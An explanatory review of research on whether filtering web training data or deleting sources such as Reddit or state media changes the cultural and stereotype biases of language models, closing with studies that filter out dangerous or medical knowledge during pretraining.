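The pipeline has about a 5% chance of matching two documents that share half their sequences, and about a 92% chance of matching two that share 80%. It keeps one document from each group of matches.

It isn't obvious whose share of the data deduplication reduces. It could reduce the Western share if websites copy Western news stories more often than others. But Penedo and colleagues then repeat some of the remaining documents up to ten times in training, depending on how many copies each one originally had. Pages that nobody had copied appear only once, because the other filters removed such pages at an above-average rate. This may favour a widely reposted article over a local blog, although the researchers did not compare the effects by country.

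### The 2026 audits

Two recent studies tested several filters on the same material. The first, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), began by surveying 55 technical reports on language models and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out. Developers chose trusted sources, followed links from sites such as Reddit, used quality or toxicity classifiers, applied word lists and other rules, blocked whole websites, had people help with the selection, or cited an internal safety policy. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 described no such filtering, so outsiders can't tell what those companies removed.

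Stranisci and Hardmeier then tried seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. They looked for names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped these people by gender and as "Western" or "post-colonial". The post-colonial group includes some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, so it isn't the same as non-Western. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

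| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list (mostly sexual terms) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list (slurs) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
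| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as model | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links as model | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed women at higher rates than men. Pornography is part of the reason. Among Western women, these filters removed "pornographic actor" more often than any other occupation. The quality classifiers instead removed men at higher rates. They were also poor at removing harmful text. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences the other filters flagged.

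The filters showed no consistent gap in removal rates between Western and post-colonial people. The C4 list removed mentions of Western people at higher rates, Hatebase removed mentions of post-colonial people at higher rates, and results for the quality classifiers were mixed. Before any filtering, post-colonial people accounted for 16.1% of the mentions. Applying the removal rates to the original counts gives a share of 15.9% after the Wikipedia-based classifier and 16.5% after the other one. Western people dominated the sample because they dominated the web pages, and none of the seven filters changed that much. However, the test covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and the filters could remove unknown people's accounts of their own lives at higher rates.

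Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, report much larger gaps. They tested four filters on sentences from the same archive that mention a gender or a part of the world. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged by three of the filters and by Meta's guardrail, Llama Guard. (The fourth filter, HateBERT, flagged under 1% for every group.)

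| Sentences mentioning | C4 word list | Hatebase | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 51.8 |
| Northern America | 64.7 | 6.7 | 22.4 | 30.3 |
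| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 |
| Southern Asia | 43.4 | 1.8 | 45.2 | 25.8 |
| Western Asia | 34.6 | 15.8 | 29.8 | 7.5 |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated the rates among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the C4 list's 99.3% for Central America is not a share of all mentions of the region. A region with a lower rate can therefore lose more text. Suppose the filters flag 100 out of 10,000 sentences about Central America, 99 of them because of the C4 list. The list's rate is 99%, but it has removed only 1% of the mentions. If the filters flag 300 out of 10,000 sentences about Western Europe, and the list accounts for 46% of those, it has removed 1.4%.

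The figures don't quite fit that description either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for Western Europe they add up to 90.5%. So it is unclear what the rates are percentages of. The sentences must have been heavily preselected, though, since the same word list removed only 1.6% to 4.2% of mentions in the other study.

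Many of the sentences for Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations' scheme, plausibly came from pornographic or escort sites that use nationalities as search terms. This would explain why the list of sexual words flagged nearly all of them and the list of slurs almost none. Deleting such pages would take away little of a model's knowledge of Mexican culture and might weaken a stereotype about Mexican women.

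The rates also don't separate the West from other regions. The C4 list flagged sentences about Southern and Western Asia less often than sentences about Western Europe, and Llama Guard's rate for Western Asia was almost as low as its rate for Western Europe. No African region had the 50 sentences required for the main analysis, so the audit can't show how these systems treat text about Africa.

The study gives better evidence that the filters misjudge individual sentences. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and judged whether each should be removed. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. The Dolma classifier, for example, flagged a sentence explaining how to examine a wart. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary text could be lower. Two students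 also can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful.

### Have newer pipelines fixed this?

They have fixed some of it, mainly for languages other than English. Earlier multilingual collections often used the same rules for every language, which suits neither Chinese, with its short words, nor German, with its long ones. Penedo and colleagues adjust the rules to each language. The minimum confidence for language identification, for example, is

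threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − σ))

where the median and the standard deviation σ come from the confidence scores for that language. If a language has a median of 0.5 and a σ of 0.1, the threshold is 0.4. A fixed threshold of 0.7, which one earlier collection used, would delete most of its pages. The pipeline also blocks adult websites by their addresses, which is less likely to catch a medical article than C4's word list.

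To choose the other thresholds, they trained 207 small models on nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Thai. Models trained on the finished data beat those trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of 14 languages.

But the thresholds vary by language, not by country, so a Spanish-language page from Honduras has to pass the same test as one from Spain. Many languages also have little text left to filter. Of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in the final collection, 1,320 get more than half their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model can learn a language's grammar from a translated Bible, but it won't learn much about the speakers' customs, such as what they serve at weddings.

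Quality classifiers are spreading to other languages too. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a later version of this collection with separate classifiers for 20 languages. Such classifiers don't always work. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes three that were trained for an Arabic model. On one test set, two of them did not correctly identify any of the high-quality documents.

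Some developers also filter by political viewpoint, which could affect a model's Western outlook more directly. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter that targets Russian state media and other Russian text with strong anti-Western sentiment. The filter is meant to keep out propaganda, but it also removes criticism of the West.

### How good is the case for filtering?

Developers have good reasons to filter. The raw web is full of spam, repeated menus and pornography, and training on them leaves less time for useful text. In Penedo and colleagues' experiments, rules that remove low-quality pages improved results in all nine languages. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some people would rather not have their writing in a training set, so removing it doesn't always harm them.

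*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) adds that quality classifiers help because they remove the worst text, not because the remaining text resembles Wikipedia. This weakens the claim that developers must prefer the prose of educated Westerners to get a good model. It also suggests that a more lenient cutoff might provide much of the benefit while keeping many unusual but harmless pages.

The performance gains from strict educational filters are less certain. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), training on FineWeb-Edu instead of a less selective web corpus raised accuracy on a reasoning task by 5.0 percentage points in a model with 240 million parameters, but lowered it by 4.4 points in one with a billion. Developers who test filters only on very small models could therefore pick the wrong ones for larger models.

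The main weakness in the developers' case is that their tests seldom measure what worries the critics. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't select their tests for cultural alignment and that the tests don't cover bias or diversity. For example, a filter could delete most descriptions of Ghanaian weddings without affecting a model's mathematics score.

Removing local text might even improve a model's scores on some tests. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, a study from Amazon, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) rated web pages on a scale from "highly localized", such as local news and customs, to "completely universal", such as mathematics. Models trained only on the universal pages did better at mathematics and coding, and slightly worse on a broad knowledge exam that includes law and regional history. A developer who cared only about mathematics and coding would have a reason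 to delete local text from everywhere, including America. Varshney and colleagues recommend keeping some local text where broad knowledge matters, and suggest using the same ratings to find local knowledge in other languages.

Some evidence suggests that a filter can raise a model's test scores while making it worse at understanding other cultures, though this evidence comes from models that learn from captioned images. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Pouget and colleagues in which keeping only English captions improved results on Western-centric tests but damaged cultural understanding.

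The critics' audits show that filters delete harmless text, and sometimes delete more of it from particular groups, but they don't show that filtering made the resulting models more Western. The regional differences in the text audits are mostly modest, and the web was heavily Western before anyone filtered it. Turning the filters off would therefore leave most of the imbalance in place and bring back the spam.

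Better filters seem more promising, and developers build them when they notice a loss. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a standard set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the text in the model's science, code and mathematics pages, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. The model's developers avoided this by sorting pages by subject and filtering each subject separately. They could do something similar for recipes, local news and family advice from countries with little text online, but they would first need a test that shows what the model is missing.

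## Does deleting a data source remove the bias?

The most direct test is a *source ablation*, in which researchers train otherwise identical models with and without one data source and compare the results. Such experiments are rare because each comparison requires pretraining another model. In the best set of them, which measured social stereotypes, removing a single source changed the overall scores by less than changing the random seed can. One other experiment shows that a particular kind of text can shift a model's answers considerably, but the text was political and the researchers added it instead of removing it.

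### Twenty-five models that differ only in their data

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested 25 models from DataDecide, a public collection that Magnusson and colleagues built in 2025. Each model has about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The models share a design and training settings, and only the data recipe varies.

One recipe is Dolma 1.7, a version of the corpus behind OLMo-7B. Four others each leave out part of it: Reddit, Flan (a collection of tasks with worked answers), computer code, or both code and mathematics. Every model is trained on the same number of tokens, so a model trained without Reddit gets more of everything else, and the comparison measures the effect of replacing Reddit with more of the rest of Dolma.

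Yahia and colleagues used two English stereotype tests. A revised version of CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as one claiming that old people can't learn new tricks and one claiming the same of young people. The part of StereoSet they used has 2,106 items of a similar kind. For each pair, they calculated how probable the model found each sentence, and then

score = (number of pairs where log P(s) / bytes(s) > log P(a) / bytes(a)) / (number of pairs)

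Here s is the stereotyped sentence, a is the other one, and bytes is the sentence's length in bytes, about one per letter in English. Dividing by length keeps the model from preferring a sentence just because it is shorter. A model that prefers the stereotype in 60 pairs out of 100 scores 60%, and 50% is supposed to be neutral. The score measures how often the model prefers the stereotype, not how strongly.

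### What removing a source changed

The table gives the overall scores in percent.

| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| All of Dolma 1.7 | 56.17 | 60.97 |
| Without Reddit | 56.29 | 60.40 |
| Without Flan | 55.28 | 61.40 |
| Without code | 57.07 | 61.59 |
| Without code or mathematics | 56.47 | 61.59 |

Removing Reddit increased the number of stereotyped choices by two out of 1,677 on the first test and reduced it by 12 out of 2,106 on the second. People who propose deleting data to reduce prejudice have sources like Reddit in mind, so the result is disappointing.

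The totals obscure some changes in both directions. Without Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved closer on one test and further away on the other. Whether deleting Reddit reduced racial stereotypes therefore depends on the test used.

Even these movements may be noise. A model's training also depends on its random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. To see how much this matters, Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of the overall score was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. If two models differ only by seed, the typical gap between them is larger than that, because both scores vary:

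σ_gap = √2 × σ_seed

This gives 1.7 points for CrowS-Pairs and 1.2 for StereoSet. As a rough guide, a gap has to exceed twice these figures, or about 3.4 and 2.4 points, before it is hard to put down to the seed. None of the four deletions moved either total by even one point. (The guide is rough because the Pythia models are smaller than the DataDecide ones and trained on a different corpus.)

All four deletions raised the scores for physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs and religion on StereoSet, but the four comparisons are not independent because they all use the same model trained on all of Dolma. If that model happened to score low on these topics, every deletion would seem to make things worse. The physical appearance score is also based on only 72 pairs, and changing the seed alone moved it by as much as 19.44 points.

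Replacing much more of the data had a slightly clearer effect. DataDecide includes mixtures of Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, a corpus of filtered web pages.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 56.17 | 57.66 | 58.56 | 58.62 | 59.15 |
| StereoSet | 60.97 | 61.82 | 61.40 | 63.49 | 61.92 |

Yahia and colleagues conclude that mixing has no steady effect because the mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored higher on StereoSet than either corpus alone. The CrowS-Pairs scores, however, rise at every step. Five scores in random order would do that only once in 120 times, so the mixture probably affects the score on that test. The effect is small, since replacing one corpus entirely with the other changed the score by three points.

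Quality filters gave mixed results too. Keeping only the 10% of documents that one classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for the Falcon+CC corpus but lowered it by 1.85 for DCLM-Baseline. Variation between random seeds could easily explain the drop, but not the rise. On StereoSet, the same filter raised the score for both corpora, by 2.00 points for Falcon+CC and 1.00 for DCLM-Baseline.

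The largest change came from an educational filter like the one behind FineWeb-Edu. When it kept only the top 3% of documents in DCLM-Baseline, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.15% to 52.00%, the lowest of all 25 models. This is the best evidence in the study that choosing different text can weaken stereotypes. But the filter selects one style of writing from every website, which is very different from removing a source. The StereoSet score fell by only two points, to 59.97%, a drop that differences between random seeds could explain.

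### Nationality, religion and the trouble with 50%

Nationality and religion are the topics closest to culture in these tests, but the questions about them concern stereotypes, such as whether Italians are lazy, rather than the cultural default. The table compares the standard deviation (SD) of the scores across the 25 recipes and across the ten seeds, in percentage points.

| Test and topic | Items | Range across recipes | SD | Range across seeds | SD |
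|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, nationality | 216 | 44.4–54.2 | 2.4 | 39.8–48.6 | 2.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 111 | 39.6–52.3 | 2.9 | 35.1–40.5 | 1.7 |
| StereoSet, religion | 79 | 58.2–69.6 | 2.7 | 60.8–69.6 | 2.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 320 | 55.0–66.6 | 2.8 | 56.9–61.3 | 1.3 |

For nationality, changing the data recipe affected the scores no more than changing the seed did. The recipes include six different corpora and several strict filters, so this is a fairly broad test, although each recipe had only one run. Data seems to matter more for gender, where scores varied about twice as much across recipes as across seeds.

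The religion scores also show that 50% isn't a reliable neutral point on CrowS-Pairs. A one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 20.7% on religion before any training, when it had learned nothing. It scored 38.4% on nationality and 46.1% overall. The average religion score of 44.5% across the recipes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models prefer sentences that go against religious stereotypes.

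The cause is probably the division by length. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so the sentence with fewer tokens per letter comes out as more likely. If "Muslim" and "Christian" are each one token, the sentence with "Christian" has more letters for the same number of tokens, so it is rated more likely. In a pair whose stereotype is about Muslims, that counts as avoiding the stereotype. Training then raises the religion score from about 21% to about 40%, so the model has learned associations even though its score stays below 50%. A deletion that moves a score towards 50% therefore hasn't necessarily made the model fairer.

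A model can also score close to 50%, the score that indicates no bias, because it has learned nothing about the subject. For *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 pairs of sentences about stereotypes that Indonesians recognise, such as whether Sundanese people are friendly or cold. On the pairs about identity and demographics in Indonesian, Sailor2 8B, a model built for Southeast Asia, favoured the stereotype 77.4% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers had discarded everything that wasn't in English, scored 50.5%, probably because its training data contained too little about the Sundanese for it to learn the stereotype.

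*IndoBias* also comes closest to comparing data sources on a test from outside the West. Hanif and colleagues trained a small model, IndoBERT, from scratch on one Indonesian corpus at a time. The model trained on general web pages preferred the stereotype in 58.5% of pairs, compared with 55.5% for Wikipedia and 54.6% for news articles. The researchers attribute the difference to human editing of encyclopedias and newspapers. That is plausible, but the gap between the web and news models is only about 21 pairs out of 544, and the study doesn't report repeated runs with different seeds.

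In the same experiments, adding text in Javanese and Sundanese raised the stereotype scores in nearly every language tested. Text by members of a culture contains that culture's prejudices along with its knowledge. Someone who used these scores to decide what to delete might well remove local text and so widen the cultural knowledge gap.

No published experiment seems to have removed a data source and then measured the model's cultural default. Much of the work for one is already done, because the DataDecide models, which include versions trained with and without Reddit, are public. They are too small to hold a useful conversation, but researchers could measure whether they assign a higher probability to a Western or an Arab dish in the same sentence, as Naous and Xu did with other models. If removing Reddit made little difference to the results, that would be much better evidence about Western-centric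 bias than any stereotype score, though larger models might still behave differently.

### Why one source makes so little difference

The likeliest explanation is that the same associations appear all over the corpus. Yahia and colleagues measured them with *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often each appears at all:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))] = log₂ [(times u appears near v) × M / (count of u × count of v)]

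M is the number of words in the corpus, and "near" means within 40 words. (The researchers also add 1 to each count, so that a pair of words that never meet doesn't produce the logarithm of zero.)

Suppose a corpus of a billion words mentions Italy 100,000 times. "Lazy" appears 10,000 times, 256 of them near "Italy", and "diligent" appears 5,000 times, 32 of them near "Italy". The PMI is log₂ 256 = 8 for "lazy" and log₂ 64 = 6 for "diligent". The difference of 2 means that "Italy" is four times as strongly associated with "lazy" as with "diligent" in the corpus, after adjusting for how common the words are.

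Suppose that a quarter of the passages linking Italy with laziness come from one website, which contributes little else. Deleting it leaves 192 of these passages and lowers the PMI from 8 to 7.6, so most of the difference remains. If the website contained the same proportion of such passages as the rest of the corpus, deleting it would not change the PMI, because all the counts would shrink by the same factor.

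Yahia and colleagues compared these differences with the preferences of OLMo 2 and Pythia. The models tended to prefer the stereotype more for pairs whose words were more strongly linked in the corpus. This relationship held after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. It was absent before training and appeared by training step 2,000. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if models learn stereotypes the same way they learn other word associations, such as "knife" with "fork".

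The models also learn stereotypes early. In the billion-parameter OLMo 2, stereotype scores rose most steeply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. In a separate run from the same starting weights, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% to 54.0% in 5,000 steps and reached 57.7% after 20,000, about 1% of the way through. The scores then stayed fairly level through the rest of training, including post-training, though not every study finds that post-training changes so little.

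The experiment doesn't show that cleaning only the first 7% of the data would be enough. The model trained on similar text throughout pretraining, so nothing in the later data would have changed its associations. If developers cleaned only the beginning, the model might learn the stereotypes a little later. To find out, researchers would have to change the data partway through pretraining.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. This is reasonable given their timing results, but their comparison of 25 recipes offers little guidance on what to change. Most of the recipes produced similar stereotype profiles, and the one that differed most had lost 97% of its documents.

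Choosing individual documents is more precise than deleting a whole website, but it has a similar problem. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took a saved version of a partly trained model, edited only the documents that seemed relevant to a behaviour, and repeated that stretch of training. To study gender stereotypes about jobs, they swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned those jobs. To study factual knowledge, they looked for documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as France and Paris.

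Researchers have found that neither counting words that appear together nor searching for relevant text fully explains what a model knows or how it is biased. The documents that lead a model to default to a Western perspective are probably even harder to find, because they share no obvious keywords.

### A source that did change the answers

Sources can still matter. The best evidence is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Nature article about Chinese state media. However, it measures how favourably models describe a government, not stereotypes or cultural defaults.

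Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model that had seen very little Chinese, extra pretraining on articles that China's central government had scripted and told newspapers to print. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar topics, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same training in following English instructions. GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a copy without the extra pretraining. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

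After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the difference was obvious in some answers. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news described it as a democracy.

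The comparison with unscripted news is the most valuable part of the experiment because both sets of articles were in Chinese, came from state-controlled media and covered similar events. The scripted wording itself therefore seems to have had an effect. However, the effect of adding text doesn't show what deleting the same amount would do. If 100,000 documents carry the same message, training on 6,400 of them may be enough for a model to learn it for the first time, but deleting 6,400 would leave 93,600 in the training data.

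The design also probably exaggerates the effect. Waight and colleagues trained the model on the articles at the end of its pretraining, and they point out that text seen later tends to have more influence. They also trained a small add-on instead of the whole model, and they acknowledge that they couldn't compare a commercial system with a version that had never seen state media. A slightly more favourable answer counts as a full win, so an 80% win rate doesn't mean that the answers were 80% more favourable.

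Real chatbots show a matching pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with the answers translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%. Across 37 countries whose languages few people speak elsewhere, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably four models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to describe its government in the local language. Differences in what ordinary people write could explain part of this, which is why the training experiment matters.

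Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. Chinese state media meets the first two conditions very well. The text behind a Western default meets only the first. Millions of unconnected people wrote it in their own words, and much of it is in English, which is the most common language in the data and is used in many countries. Government scripts are therefore about as easy to target by deletion as any text could be, and success with them would be only weak evidence that deletion would work on text like American recipe blogs.

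### The copies on other websites

Even government-scripted text is hard to remove by deleting websites. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus of web pages, for documents that shared long runs of words with government-scripted articles or articles from an official Communist Party app. They found 3.1 million such documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

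Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Blocking all of those domains would remove about 370,000 of the 3.1 million matches and leave the other 2.7 million.

Blocking domains would also remove a lot of other text. Pages from China's government and court websites make up about 3.1 million, or 1.65%, of the Chinese documents. At most 370,000 of them closely resemble the scripted material, so at least seven out of eight don't. Some of the rest will still express the government's views in different wording, but many are presumably notices, forms and court records.

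Deleting state-controlled outlets from the training data would not remove the quotations that other outlets picked up from them. Schlessinger and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference*, estimate that when another Russian outlet used a quotation after state-controlled media had used it, the earlier use caused the later one in 24.2% of cases on average. For the radio station Echo of Moscow, the figure was 24.7%.

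Searching for copied wording works better than blocking domains. Waight and colleagues used it to find the 88% that blocking domains would miss. But the search requires the original scripts, and there are no such scripts for a Western default.

### What deletion would cost

Deleting state media would remove a very small share of the pages in English or Chinese but a large share in some smaller languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, built a dataset called WorldStateMedia by searching the FineWeb corpora for the web addresses of state-owned and public news outlets. They divided the outlets into government-controlled and editorially independent ones. The last column below multiplies the first two to give the share of each language's pages that a developer would remove by deleting only the controlled outlets.

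| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets | Share of all pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media accounts for 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora and looked for different material, but counting web addresses would be expected to give a lower figure than counting copied text. The figures in the table probably leave out many copies.

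If the controlled outlets stay in the Uyghur data, a model learns part of what it knows about Uyghur life from governments with a political interest in it, presumably including China's. Deleting them removes a tenth of the available pages, including news articles, which are among the few Uyghur-language sources on current events. The remaining pages in a small language may be mostly religious texts and encyclopedia entries, as Penedo and colleagues found for many languages in the same corpus.

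Deleting controlled outlets could make the English data more Western. The classification counts the public broadcasters of Britain, Canada, Australia and Ireland as independent, so their pages would stay. It counts the state media of Qatar (which includes Al Jazeera), Singapore and South Africa as controlled. Those three countries supply about 12 million English pages in the dataset, all of which would be deleted. Each label may be defensible, but a rule that looks neutral would remove a large amount of news written outside the West.

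The labels also change. The database behind them classified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, as independent until 2025, when it reclassified the agency as controlled. A developer who applied the rule in 2024 would have kept Voice of America articles that the same rule would have deleted a year later.

Removing sources can leave the remaining ones with more influence, and something like this has already happened by accident in English web crawls. Among the state media pages in these crawls, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the last part of the rise to publishers blocking the software that collects pages for the crawls. Independent outlets blocked it much more than controlled ones did, so their pages fell several-fold. The effect on the whole corpus is small, because state media of both kinds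 made up only 0.19% of English pages by 2025.

Developers could instead keep a source and label its text by origin. *MAPLE* (2026) trained models with between 500 million and 3 billion parameters from scratch on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. These models were better than models trained without labels at changing their answers when the place in a question changed, and the web address alone provided most of the benefit. This result concerns local knowledge and how well a model uses it. A Western default could remain, because a prompt that names no country gives the model no label to use.

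## Why does filtering work for some knowledge but not for a general perspective?

Removing Reddit hardly changed how often models preferred stereotypes, but researchers have used filtering to train models that know almost nothing about certain kinds of dangerous biology, or about medicine. The experiments below measured scientific knowledge, general behaviour or simple preferences. None measured a cultural default, so they apply to Western-centric bias only by analogy.

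### Removing a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to release a model's weights publicly without releasing knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, filtered in different ways or not at all.

The filter used a list of technical terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues deleted every document with at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared almost half of them. So the strict filter probably deleted a lot of harmless biology, but O'Brien and colleagues preferred deleting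 too much to missing something.

They tested the models on questions about related facts that are not dangerous in themselves. The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to rate each possible answer separately. These models showed no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. However, they could still answer the dangerous-biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

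Anthropic got a weaker result when it filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful abilities.

### Removing single tokens

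A harmless document can contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject, so Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove medical knowledge without damaging what the models knew about biology.

A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. It used the words before and after the token, because a word like "virus" can also refer to computers. In the more thorough of two methods, Rathi and Radford replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict it. The rest of the document stayed in the training data.

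They measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

In the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match one filtered by deleting whole documents on medical text with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Replacing tokens instead reduced that to less than one seven-thousandth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

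The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

An overzealous filter could presumably make a model just as ignorant of Ghanaian weddings.

### How hard is it to restore the knowledge?

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, over ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made the removal more durable by also training the model during pretraining to get worse at predicting medical text.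 Restoring its performance on medical text then took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that restoring the knowledge filtered out in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining that text to be the main obstacle, since the dataset they used, along with its companion datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

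That obstacle would not stop a model from regaining a Western default. The 305 million tokens amount to only about 0.06% of the model's pretraining data, and Western text is free and plentiful. A developer who removed Western text from pretraining would also have to keep it out of every later stage.

### Why a perspective is harder to find

Dangerous biology has a technical vocabulary that most documents never use, so a filter can pick out the ones that do. A cultural perspective is harder to filter because it is spread across the topics people write about, the names they give characters, the examples they choose and what they leave unexplained. For example, an American describing a family dinner seldom mentions that it takes place in America.

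This matters for the cultural default, since the prompt names no country either. Suppose a corpus describes 1,000 family dinners, 900 of them American and 100 Jordanian. If 5% of the American descriptions and 60% of the Jordanian ones name the country, the descriptions that don't name it are

855 American + 40 Jordanian = 895, of which 855/895 = 95.5% are American

If a developer deletes every description that names the United States, the filter removes the 45 descriptions least likely to create the default. Of the descriptions that name no country, 95.5% are still American.

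Even when a subject is easy to recognise, filtering can leave fragments of it in the training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally quoted a phrase of French. Researchers could still get some basic French out of it. A model can probably pick up a cultural default from scattered assumptions in the same way.

Another explanation comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not on *propensities*, general tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. In earlier studies, models trained on data with less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. A Western default resembles a propensity in that it needs little precise knowledge, since a model can set a dinner in Ohio while knowing almost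 nothing about the state.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that filtering out niche scientific topics doesn't give lasting protection either, probably because the remaining text contains most of the background knowledge and the model has little left to relearn. Filtering therefore doesn't always have a lasting effect, even when the knowledge is confined to a few documents.

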